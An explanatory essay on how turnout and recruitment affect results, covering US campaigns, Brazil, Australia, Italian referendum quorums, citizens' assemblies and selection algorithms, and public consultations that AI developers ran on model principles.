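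The effects of these contacts seem to have added up. Ten calls at 0.4 points each, two letters at 0.7 and two visits at 1.0 come to 7.4 points, which matches the 7 to 8 point increase in turnout that Enos and Fowler measured in the most heavily targeted states. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $87. Other things may have raised turnout too, so the match does not prove that a tenth call works as well as the first.

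Neither party seems to have gained much. To compare the two campaigns, Enos and Fowler used race, gender and income to predict which party people favored, and divided them into six categories. Turnout rose by 11.3 points in the most Republican category and 10.8 in the most Democratic. The margin formula shows how nearly such effects cancel. Suppose each category had a million members and 90% of them supported their party:

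Republican gain: 1,000,000 × 0.113 × 0.8 = 90,400

Democratic gain: 1,000,000 × 0.108 × 0.8 = 86,400

About 221,000 extra people would vote, but the margin would move by only 4,000 votes. If the Democrats had stopped mobilizing, the margin would have moved by 90,400. Each campaign therefore had a strong reason to keep mobilizing, even though their combined efforts did little for either candidate.

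Other researchers found a small advantage for Barack Obama. Enos and Fowler (2014), in *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game*, report that Aaron Strauss compared people across states using a data company's predictions of how likely they were to vote. He estimated much smaller effects overall and a notable difference in Obama's favor. Enos and Fowler reply that those predictions already differed between contested and other states, which would hide part of the campaigns' effect. John Sides and Lynn Vavreck used the locations of campaign offices and found an advantage for Obama too small to decide the election. Enos and Fowler's own comparison is also rough, because race, gender and income are imperfect guides to whom a person supports.

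The campaigns changed who voted, even if the gains canceled out in the presidential race. Turnout rose by about 11 percentage points among likely strong partisans on both sides, but by only 5.6 and 6.9 points in the two middle categories. Voters also elected members of Congress and state legislators that day, and Enos and Fowler suggest that a more partisan electorate could make Congress and state legislatures more polarized.

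## Three votes that tested turnout: Brazil, Australia and Italy

In an ordinary majority vote, a change in turnout can reverse the result only if the people who join or drop out want something different from the people who vote regardless. Turnout alone can change the result under rules that take absence into account, such as a *quorum*, the minimum turnout needed for a decision to count.

### Brazil: more voters, similar choices

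Participatory budgeting lets residents decide directly how to spend part of a public budget. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul held such a vote every year, and the June 2014 vote covered 192 million reais. In *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) Experiment*, Peixoto, Sjoberg and Mellon used it to study how mobilized people voted, which turnout experiments can rarely measure. Facebook's researchers, for example, could look up who had voted but had no access to the ballots.

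The experiment included 43,384 people who had voted online in the previous two years and given an email address and phone number. The researchers randomly divided them into four equal groups. The first received nothing, and the second received basic information about the vote. The third also read that this was a chance to make government work on their priorities, and the fourth learned that voting could earn them extra tickets in a million-real raffle. The governor's digital office sent three emails and a text message over six days, and the email on the first day of voting linked directly to the online ballot.

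Turnout was 22.6% in the group that received nothing and 4.7 percentage points higher in the other three combined. That difference is about twelve times the direct effect of Facebook's 2010 message, probably because people could vote by following a link and because some had not known about the vote. Basic information raised turnout the most, by 5.5 points, and the raffle message raised it the least, by 3.9.

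To compare choices without exposing anyone's vote, the state agency that ran the online ballot followed a fixed order:

1. While the votes were still encrypted, it attached to each one a code for the voter's experimental group.
2. It checked for duplicates and for people voting in the wrong area.
3. It deleted names and other identifying details but kept the group code.
4. Only then did it decrypt the votes and pass them to the researchers.

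Peixoto and colleagues compare this to a polling station that gives each group a different color of ballot. The people counting can compare how the groups voted without knowing who filled in any ballot. This protects anonymity only if many people use each color. About 11,350 people in the experiment voted, across four groups and 28 regions with different ballots, so each combination of group and region had about 100 votes on average. Voters also had to trust the agency to follow the steps in order.

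The ballot listed up to 20 investment projects with their prices, and voters could pick up to four. In the group without messages, the chosen projects cost on average 65.1% of the most a voter could have spent. In the groups with messages, the figure was 0.2 points lower, well within the range of chance. Voters also chose up to two priorities for their region. Support for each category (health, infrastructure, security and everything else) differed by no more than 0.8 points between people who had received messages and people who had not.

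These small differences are less reassuring than they look, because most recipients who voted would have voted anyway. Out of every 100 recipients, 27.3 voted, and only 4.7 of those did so because of the messages. The newcomers therefore made up about 17% of the voters in their groups, which dilutes any difference between them and the others:

difference between groups = 0.17 × difference between newcomers and regular voters

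If support for health spending had been 19 points higher among newcomers, the groups would have differed by only about three points. Peixoto and colleagues calculate that they would have detected a 19-point gap 81% of the time, so they could easily have missed a gap of five or ten points. Their confidence interval for health runs from 13.5 points less support among newcomers to 8 points more. At the lower end, the messages would have reduced support for health among all voters by 2.3 points, enough to change a close ranking of priorities.

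A difference was also less likely because everyone in the experiment had voted online before. The messages brought back occasional voters, so the experiment could not show what would happen if people who had never taken part joined in. The researchers also did not compare support for individual projects, where local interests might have diverged more than over broad areas such as health.

Peixoto and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan messages can raise turnout without skewing the outcome. Their evidence suggests that the messages caused no large shift, but it comes from a vote without parties and from people who already knew the process. They expect a partisan campaign to change results by contacting its own supporters, because those people's preferences differ from the average.

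### Australia: compulsory voting and the Labor vote

Australian states made voting compulsory at different times: Queensland in 1914, Victoria in 1926, Tasmania and New South Wales in 1928, Western Australia in 1936, and South Australia in 1941. Citizens could still hand in a blank ballot, but anyone who stayed away without a valid excuse risked a small fine. Fowler used the different dates to estimate what changes when almost everyone votes.

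Under voluntary voting, poor people had been less likely to vote. In Victoria's 1877 election, according to an official return, 66% of eligible property owners voted, compared with 18% of other eligible men, who had to pay a shilling to register. Owners made up 59% of the eligible men but 84% of the voters. The fee was gone by 1899, when Victorians voted on whether to join an Australian federation, but Fowler found that property owners in the city of Bendigo were still 10 percentage points more likely to vote than other residents. Working-class Australians tended to support the Labor Party, so a law that got more of them to vote should have helped the party.

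Fowler tested this with a *difference-in-differences* comparison. If turnout rises by 25 points in a state that has just made voting compulsory, and by 2 points over the same years in states that have not changed their rules, the estimated effect of the law is 23 points. The method removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of events, such as a war or a depression, that affect all states alike. Fowler applied it to 85 state elections between 1910 and 1950.

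| Outcome | Effect of compulsory voting (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | +24.3 | 4.2 |
| Labor's share of the vote | +9.2 | 3.3 |
| Labor's share of seats | +6.9 | 4.8 |

Average turnout rose from 67% to 91%, and Labor's average vote share rose from 44% to 53%. Fowler calls the gains in both votes and seats statistically significant, but the gain in seats is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The evidence for the gain in votes is stronger. Six states is a small sample for calculating a standard error, but Fowler reports that the gain in votes stayed significant under several other methods of calculating it.

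From these averages Fowler works out how the new voters must have voted. If p is the share of them who chose Labor, then

0.67 × 0.44 + 0.24 × p = 0.91 × 0.53

which gives p = 0.78. About 78% of the people whom the law brought to the polls supported Labor, compared with 44% of those who had been voting already. If turnout had risen by just one point and the newcomers had been similar, Labor's share would have grown by about half a point.

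The 78% figure is rough, and would be about 54% at the low end of the 95% confidence interval for Labor's gain. It also holds only if existing voters did not change their minds, and the parties may have given them reasons to. In 1922 the governing Nationalist Party campaigned against "class legislation". In 1925, at the first federal election with compulsory voting, it argued that workers' wages were too low to protect them against sickness, unemployment and old age. Fowler reasonably regards such shifts as part of the law's effect, but they mean that Labor's gain could have come from both new voters and changed views among existing ones.

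This kind of comparison would also mislead if states had passed the law just as Labor was gaining ground for other reasons. Fowler finds little sign of that. Nearly everywhere, all parties supported the law because each expected it to help them, or at least to save them the cost of getting supporters to the polls. The exception was Queensland, where a Liberal government introduced it because it believed Labor was better at mobilizing voters. Labor at first opposed the law there, but won the next election. The laws did not coincide with changes in population, age, religion or manufacturing employment, and the estimate for Labor's vote barely changed when each state was allowed its own long-term trend.

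A remaining weakness is that Queensland had compulsory voting for most of the period, so the method partly uses the state as a benchmark for those that adopted the law later. This would distort the estimate if the law's effect in Queensland was still growing or fading.

Fowler also tested whether policy changed after the federal parliament made voting compulsory in 1924. He constructed a "synthetic" Australia by averaging other developed countries, weighted so that the average closely matched Australia's pension spending in 1910 and 1920. By 1930, pension spending had grown by 0.41% of GDP more in Australia than in the synthetic country, which spent just under 1% of GDP on pensions.

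To see how often such a gap would appear by chance, he repeated the calculation for 20 other countries as if each had changed its law in the 1920s. One of them had a gap as large as Australia's. Counting Australia, that makes 2 countries out of 21, or a probability of about 10%, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require. The Great Depression had also begun by 1930, and when an economy shrinks, pensions take up a larger share of it even if nobody raises them. The evidence that compulsory voting changed election results is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it changed pensions.

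### What non-voters would have chosen

Many American studies found that full turnout would have changed much less. Fowler's review includes a 2001 study by Highton and Wolfinger that found little effect on results and a 2003 study by Citrin, Schickler and Sides that found a modest gain for Democrats. Such studies usually rely on surveys to estimate how non-voters would have voted. Fowler quotes Lijphart's objection that many non-voters have not thought much about the survey questions and might choose differently if they had to vote.

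Fowler's American research studied marginal voters, people whose decision to vote depended on the weather or on which other elections were held that day. In three settings, their support for Democrats was between 5 and 47 points higher than that of regular voters. This does not contradict the survey studies. Marginal voters are only some of the people who stay home, so a small rise in turnout could favor one party even if full turnout would favor neither.

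Non-voters' preferences also change from one election to the next. In *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) checked survey participants against official turnout records and asked those who had not voted whom they would have chosen. Non-voters preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 46% to 35% in 2020, but preferred Trump to Kamala Harris by 44% to 40% in 2024.

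A weighted average shows what full turnout would have done to the national margin if these answers were accurate:

margin at full turnout = turnout × margin among voters + (1 − turnout) × margin among non-voters

In 2024, turnout was 64% and Trump led by 1.5 points among voters. With full turnout, his 4-point lead among nonvoters would have raised his overall lead to 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 4, or 2.4 points. OPB's *Trump still would have won in 2024 even if everyone had voted* (2025) gives the full-turnout result as 48% to 45%. For 2020, the same calculation raises Biden's lead from 4.5 points to about 6.7. Full turnout would not have changed the popular-vote winner in either election, but it would have helped Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2020.

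Trump's lead among 2024 non-voters is uncertain. According to ABC17 News, the survey covered 8,942 adults, of whom about 7,100 were confirmed voters. That leaves at most about 1,800 non-voters, so the four-point lead has a margin of error of at least four points. However, Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of nonvoters who stayed home* describes a second survey that also found him four points ahead among non-voters. The non-voters in that survey supported Democratic candidates for the House and Senate at higher rates than actual voters did, so their turnout might have helped Trump but hurt his party's congressional candidates.

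Uneven turnout among past voters may have mattered even if full turnout would have changed little. Hartig and colleagues found that 89% of Trump's 2020 voters voted again in 2024, compared with 85% of Biden's. Biden had received about 81 million votes, so the four-point gap amounts to roughly 3.2 million people. If they had voted like the Biden supporters who returned, Harris would have gained about 2.8 million net votes, more than Trump's national lead of 2.3 million.

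That is probably too generous to Harris, because it assumes that Biden supporters who stayed home still shared the views of those who voted. Non-voters as a whole had moved toward Trump since 2020. Some people may change their minds and stop voting as a result, so past votes don't reliably show what non-voters want now.

### Italy: when staying home counts

On 8 and 9 June 2025, Italians voted on five proposals to repeal parts of laws. Four concerned workers' rights, including the right of unlawfully dismissed employees to get their jobs back. The fifth would have let adults from outside the European Union apply for citizenship after living in Italy for five years instead of ten. Ministero dell'Interno's *Dossier Referendum 2026* (2026) explains that, under Article 75 of the constitution, a repeal passes only if a majority of all eligible voters take part and a majority of the valid votes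 are in favour.

| Proposal | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement after unlawful dismissal | 13,031,478 | 1,850,491 | 87.6% | 29.9% |
| Shorter wait for citizenship | 9,748,896 | 5,172,117 | 65.3% | 29.9% |

All five proposals failed despite winning a majority of the votes. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's right-wing allies had encouraged supporters to boycott the vote, according to Africanews' *Italy's referendum on citizenship and labour laws fails due to low turnout* (2025), and Meloni went to a polling station in Rome but did not cast a ballot.

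An example shows why a boycott makes sense for opponents. Suppose that of 100 eligible people, 40 support a proposal, 25 oppose it and 35 never vote.

| What the opponents do | Yes | No | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote No | 40 | 25 | 65% | Passes |
| Stay home | 40 | 0 | 40% | Fails |

When the 25 opponents stay home, they join the 35 people who would not have voted anyway, and the rule in effect counts all 60 as votes against. The proposal can then pass only if supporters alone make up more than half of all eligible voters. A No vote can even help the proposal by lifting turnout over the threshold.

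This could have happened with the reinstatement proposal. Turnout fell about 10.3 million people short of the quorum. If that many more opponents had voted No, the quorum would have been met and the repeal would have passed by about 13.0 million votes to 12.2 million. Opponents needed about 11.2 million extra votes to outvote the supporters, so any number between 10.3 and 11.2 million would have let the repeal pass.

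On the citizenship proposal, however, the Yes side led by only 4.6 million votes. Opponents who abstained could have voted No without risk of helping the proposal pass, because their votes would have overturned that lead long before turnout reached the quorum.

How much the boycott contributed is harder to determine. Istituto Cattaneo, an Italian research institute, considered the quorum out of reach from the start in its analysis *Referendum 2025* (2025). Turnout among voters living in Italy was 30.6%. In earlier referendums of this type since 2000, it had averaged 34.7%, or 27.3% excluding the unusually popular 2011 votes on nuclear power and public water.

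Abstention did follow party lines. The institute estimated this by comparing polling-station results in ten cities with those from the 2024 European elections. In eight of the ten, at least 83% of people who had voted for Meloni's party in 2024 stayed away from the reinstatement vote. Among supporters of the main left-wing parties, estimated abstention was at or near zero in most cities. The zeros show that the method is rough, because no party gets all its supporters to vote, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

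A boycott also weakens ballot secrecy. When most opponents stay home, anyone seen at a polling station has probably come to vote Yes, and a person under pressure from an employer or relatives may prefer not to be seen there.

Italy's referendums on constitutional amendments have no quorum, so opponents can win only by voting. In March 2026, more than 27 million people voted on a judicial reform, and No won with 53.75%, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. But the higher turnout may be due as much to the subject as to the lack of a quorum. Only 34.1% of eligible voters took part in the first constitutional referendum, in 2001, according to the Ministero dell'Interno. The amendment passed with 64.2% of the vote, but the same turnout would have invalidated a referendum to repeal a law.

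Istituto Cattaneo reports that repeal referendums missed the quorum on two of ten occasions before 1999 and on seven of eight afterwards. Turnout in Italian elections of all kinds fell over the same decades, so opponents' tactics cannot account for the whole change. But opponents had learned from the 1999 vote, on abolishing the proportional part of the electoral system, that a small shortfall in turnout could defeat a popular proposal. More than 21 million people voted Yes and fewer than 2 million voted No, but the proposal failed because turnout was 49.6%, about 207,000 voters short of the quorum. The electoral rolls included many Italians living abroad who did not vote in referendums, and the institute considers this the main reason for the shortfall.

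Turnout in 1999 fell short of the quorum by 0.42% of the electorate, close to the 0.39-point direct effect of Facebook's message in 2010. A reminder that raised turnout by half a point would have allowed the repeal to pass, even if all the extra voters had voted No. When a vote has a quorum, a reminder sent to everyone favors the Yes side, and the sender can change the result without knowing what the recipients want.

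## Recruitment and attendance in citizens' assemblies and public panels on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of a few dozen to a few hundred people, chosen partly at random, who spend several days learning about an issue, discussing it and voting on recommendations. Because the group is much smaller than the electorate in a referendum, replacing five or ten members can reverse a close vote. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, counted more than 40 organizations running such assemblies in over 25 countries. They credit two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalization of same-sex marriage and abortion.

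### Invitations and acceptances

Organizers usually invite thousands of people at random. Those who accept form the *pool*, and the organizers draw the members, or *panel*, from it.

How organizers invite people affects who can take part. Interviewers for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly knocked on doors in 2016, which tends to miss people who are seldom home. In Germany, municipalities keep the registers of residents, so the organizers of a national assembly must choose which towns to ask for addresses. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops ways to spread invitation letters over a limited number of towns and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. One of its rules is that, among the chosen towns, a larger town should get at least as many letters as a smaller one. Even so, a panel could match the country in age and sex but draw its rural members from a few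 places with unusual views.

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households for its 2020 meetings, and just under 6% produced a volunteer. When so few people volunteer, a small difference in willingness between groups can greatly change the makeup of the pool.

Suppose an assembly will discuss a proposal that half of the eligible people support and half oppose. The organizers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents, without knowing which are which. If 3% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents accept, the pool contains 150 supporters and 250 opponents. A random draw of 100 members would select about 38 supporters and 62 opponents, and the supporters would have well under a 1% chance of a majority.

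The imbalance depends on the ratio between the two rates, not on the gap of two percentage points. If 33% and 35% had accepted, the panel would have had about 49 supporters.

### What quotas can restore

Organizers know that volunteers are not typical of the population. Flanigan and colleagues note, for example, that college graduates are more likely to accept an invitation. Organizers therefore set *quotas*, upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women.

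Whether quotas also restore the balance of opinion depends on why supporters and opponents accept invitations at different rates. In both cases below, half the people invited are under 50, and 3% of supporters and 5% of opponents accept overall. The organizers then fill 50 seats from each age group.

| | Opinion determines who accepts | Age determines who accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters among people under 50 | 60% | 75% |
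| Supporters among people 50 and over | 40% | 25% |
| Acceptance rate under 50 | 3% of supporters, 5% of opponents | 2% of everyone |
| Acceptance rate at 50 and over | 3% of supporters, 5% of opponents | 6% of everyone |
| Younger volunteers | 190, including 90 supporters | 100, including 75 supporters |
| Older volunteers | 210, including 60 supporters | 300, including 75 supporters |
| Supporters on the panel of 100 | 38 | 50 |

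In the right-hand case, supporters are scarce in the pool only because they tend to be young and young people seldom accept, so the age quota corrects the shortage completely. In the left-hand case, opponents of any age are keener to take part, and the quota corrects almost nothing. Quotas on sex and region would fail in the same way if opponents were keener in every region and among both men and women. The panel would still have the right number of people in each category, so the organizers would not see the problem.

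Organizers could add a quota on opinion. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. That balances the parties, but the Democrats who volunteer for an assembly on nuclear power may view it differently from other Democrats. To set a quota on the issue itself, organizers would need to know how the whole population divides on it. Censuses don't record that, and the people who answer opinion polls are also volunteers.

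Quotas on single traits also leave combinations of traits uncontrolled, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. A panel of 50 young men and 50 older women would meet quotas of half women and half young people but include no young women. Setting a quota for every combination is rarely possible, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). Six traits with four categories each give 4,096 combinations, far more than a panel has seats.

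### Equal chances among volunteers

Once organizers have a pool of volunteers and a set of quotas, they need a way to draw the panel. Quotas inevitably give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others. In the right-hand case above, 100 younger volunteers compete for 50 seats and 300 older volunteers for the other 50, so a younger volunteer has a 50% chance and an older one about 17%.

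Older selection algorithms often made volunteers' chances of selection much more unequal than the quotas required. They picked members one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to cause a quota violation later. This usually produced a panel that met the quotas, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN that calculates each person's chance of selection before a panel is drawn. It finds the lottery over valid panels that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few. It computes the fairest lottery over those, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no further panel would help. A random draw from the final lottery then selects the panel.

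The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on ten real pools. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. In pool after pool, the older algorithm gave very low chances to people with certain combinations of traits, so it may have regularly kept out the same kinds of people. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organization that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

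Choosing fairly among volunteers does not make the panel representative of people who declined. In the left-hand case above, younger and older volunteers would have nearly equal chances of a seat, at 26% and 24%. The panel would still have 38 supporters, because a fair lottery reproduces the balance of opinion among the people who enter it.

### Volunteers who misreport their traits

If scarce traits improve a volunteer's chances of selection, some volunteers have a reason to falsely claim them. Organizers can check age against an identity document, but education is harder to verify and political opinion nearly impossible.

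The selection algorithm LEXIMIN is especially vulnerable to volunteers who misreport their characteristics. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), the gain from misreporting can grow almost without limit as the pool gets larger. An ordinary volunteer in a large pool has a tiny chance of a seat, but someone who claims exactly the combination of characteristics needed to fill the quotas may be almost certain of one.

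*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) compares definitions of equal chances of selection. Keeping the highest individual chance as low as possible limits what a volunteer can gain by lying, but it can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance. Raising the lowest chance, as LEXIMIN does, avoids this problem but can let liars gain more. The paper proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which penalizes both very low and very high chances. On most of the real pools tested, it brought both the highest and lowest chances close to their best achievable values.

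*Maximally Random Sortition* presents a fast algorithm for the kind of draw organizers would get by picking panels at random until one met every quota. Doing this directly would take far too long. The algorithm also removes some hidden discretion. Many lotteries give each volunteer the same individual chance but seat different combinations of people together, and with LEXIMIN the choice between them depends on details of the software.

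A few people who exaggerate to get a seat may do little harm if they come from both sides of the issue. An organized group is more dangerous, because its members could fill the seats reserved for underrepresented people while the panel still looked balanced in the official figures. Goldilocks reduces the reward for such lies but cannot detect them.

### Dropout and alternates

Months can pass between selection and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos and colleagues collected dropout data from three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The researchers think this is because poorer people find it harder to cope with an illness, a change of shift or a canceled babysitter.

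Dropout can therefore undo the balance that the quotas create. The balanced panel in the right-hand case has 50 supporters among its 100 members, so a full vote would be tied. If 20% of the younger members and 4% of the older ones stay away, 42 supporters and 46 opponents remain, and the proposal is defeated.

Organizers keep *alternates* ready to fill empty seats, but must choose them before knowing who will drop out. Some recruit a complete second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others invite extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts.

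The mix of alternates affects whether a panel can keep its age balance when members drop out. Suppose a panel has 10 younger members who each have a 20% chance of dropping out and 30 older members who each have a 5% chance, and the organizers can afford four alternates. If the alternates mirror the panel, with one younger and three older people, they can replace every dropout with someone of the same age group about 35% of the time. With two younger and two older alternates, this rises to 55%. With three younger and one older, it falls to 49%.

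Real panels have many overlapping quotas, so organizers cannot work this out by hand. Assos and colleagues look for the set of alternates that minimizes

expected shortfall = sum over all possible sets of dropouts of (probability of that set × quota violations left after the best replacements)

A panel of 40 has about a trillion possible sets of dropouts, too many to check individually. The researchers instead use past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, simulate a manageable number of dropout sets, and choose the alternates that perform best across the simulations. In tests on real assemblies, their method kept panels closer to the quotas than the usual practices did and needed fewer alternates.

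They also compared two ways to measure the shortfall, one that counts any violated quota as a complete failure and one that measures how far the panel is from each quota. The second is safer because small errors in the estimated dropout rates worsen the result only in proportion, whereas under the first they can lead to a very poor choice of alternates. This matters because the available dropout data were poorly suited to the task.

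The method assumes that members drop out independently of each other, since they are usually strangers. A rail strike or a snowstorm could break that assumption by keeping away everyone from one region. The alternates restore only the traits covered by quotas. If members who expect to lose the vote are more likely to stop coming, replacing them with people of the same age and education may not bring back their views.

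### Replacement members in Ireland

Replacing members in a hurry creates its own risks. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members besides its chair and met over about a year and a half. The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records 53 replacement members, more than half the number of seats, although some seats may have been refilled more than once. Eleven of the replacements joined between the first and second meetings. Climate Assembly UK met over a few months and lost far fewer people, with 108 of the 110 selected taking part.

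The polling company Red C recruited the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. It had agreed to strict rules, according to a 2018 statement by the assembly. Interviewers started at a random address in an assigned district, called at every nth house and filled quotas for sex, age and social class. They could not accept applications or recruit friends or relatives together. In 2016 they recruited 99 substitutes alongside the 99 members, but by the end of 2017 the assembly needed to recruit again.

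Red C found 13 replacements over the Christmas period, in time for a meeting on 13 and 14 January 2018. After the meeting, the assembly's staff discovered in a random check that one recruiter had found seven of the 13 by phone, through the recruiter's own friends and family. RTÉ's *Red C suspends Citizens' Assembly recruiter* reported that Red C apologized and suspended the recruiter. The seven could no longer take part in the assembly.

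The seven members had already voted, however, at a meeting about how Ireland should hold referendums, including ways to raise turnout. Laffoy concluded that nobody could determine the majority view on four questions. On one, 52% had favored a ranked-choice count for referendums with more than two options, and on another, 51% had favored voting over several days. Even if all 99 members had voted, a split of 52% to 48% would have been a lead of only about four votes. The assembly did not subtract the seven members' votes, presumably because the ballots were secret.

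Quotas would not have revealed this, because the seven could have matched the required ages, sexes and social classes and still have come from one person's social circle. There is no evidence that the recruiter wanted a particular result, and an audit found no other cases, but Red C carried out that audit itself. The assembly had voted on abortion the year before, and a national referendum on it was due in May 2018. The Pro Life Campaign, which opposed legalization, called for a full audit of the recruitment (Irish Examiner, *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*). Laffoy said the incident had not affected any earlier topic, since the seven had attended only the January meeting.

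Soon after its first meeting in 2016, the assembly had also replaced a member because he had previously belonged to a pro-choice group, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges*. Members had to confirm that they were not campaigning on any of the issues before the assembly. Excluding campaigners keeps lobby groups out, but it also affects the assembly's composition if one side of an issue has more campaigners.

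### Who speaks and who sets the agenda

Who attends affects the discussion as well as the final vote. Assemblies often divide into small tables. If a panel of 100 with 38 supporters splits at random into tables of eight, about one table in eight will have no supporters or only one. With 50 supporters, this would happen at about one table in thirty. A lone supporter may say little, and the others at the table then hear few arguments for the proposal.

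Organizers can try to even out speaking time. Stanford University's online platform for group discussions, for example, automatically manages the queue of speakers and encourages quiet members to talk.

People outside the panel can also have considerable influence, and even a representative panel may have to choose among options written by unrepresentative people. According to *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, a committee drawn mainly from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities set the agenda for the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Ordinary members had two seats on the committee, which rotated between sessions. Nineteen technical experts advised the convention, and six legal experts helped turn its proposals into legislation. A separate group of three guarantors monitored the impartiality of the process.

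### The public constitution for an AI model

AI developers have used similar methods to ask the public how their models should behave. Anthropic ran the Collective Constitutional AI project in 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team chose participants and turned the public's suggestions and votes into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train a model.

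The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But going by that figure, which came from a different question, the filter could have excluded up to two in five adults. People who had paid no attention to AI might well have wanted different things from it.

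Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to cast 30 votes before writing a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants wrote 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicate, hateful, unclear and irrelevant ones. The researchers also dropped some requests that training on a constitution could not fulfill, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

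Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.45, while one with 75% in both scores 0.56. The researchers added the highest-scoring statements to the constitution until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. Statements needed a score of at least 0.723 to be included.

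This rule partly protects against uneven recruitment, because adding more people from one opinion group does not change a statement's score if the newcomers vote like the rest of their group. It does not correct for people who are missing from both groups. Suppose 86% of each group agree with a statement, which gives it a score of 0.74 and a place in the constitution. If the filter had excluded 30% of adults, spread evenly over the two groups, and only 70% of those excluded agreed, support among all adults would be 81% in each group. The score would fall to 0.66, and the statement would be left out.

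The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

Anthropic had not promised to adopt the public constitution and kept using its own for its products. However, it added one principle from the project, on disability rights, when it released its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution for Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Anthropic describes that document as an account of its own intentions for the model.

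### OpenAI's panel and its follow-up

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey had about as many participants but covered 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could write in their own language. In Chile or Mexico, that probably excluded most of the population and favored people with more education. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement introduced selection bias.

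The participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. They did not vote on the Model Spec or read it in full. OpenAI then used another AI model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

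OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the most fundamental rules. It did not ask the survey participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI later invited the same people back. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 685 of the roughly 1,000 original participants returned, and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them. Both groups helped test lists of criteria that the original participants had written and rated, such as giving evidence from both sides of a debate. When one answer met the criteria better than another, returning and new participants each preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The returning group therefore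 does not seem to have been very unusual, but the test cannot show what the people who did not return would have preferred.

The shorter version of these lists depends more on who takes part. On average, about 17 participants contributed to the criteria for each prompt, and the researchers kept up to four highly rated criteria that did not conflict. Replacing a few participants could therefore change which criteria were kept. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views in their sample. They also state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so the company has no obligation to follow them.

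### Panels run with several companies

Some later exercises gave participants more time for discussion. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, worked on it with Stanford University. Participants read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups online, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Universities and nonprofits checked the materials for balance. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more willing if users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

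Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the forum as public consultation and does not commit the company to any of the conclusions. Meta held an earlier forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A company official told Democracy Technologies that Meta was still working out how best to use such input, but that its commitment was "very real". Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

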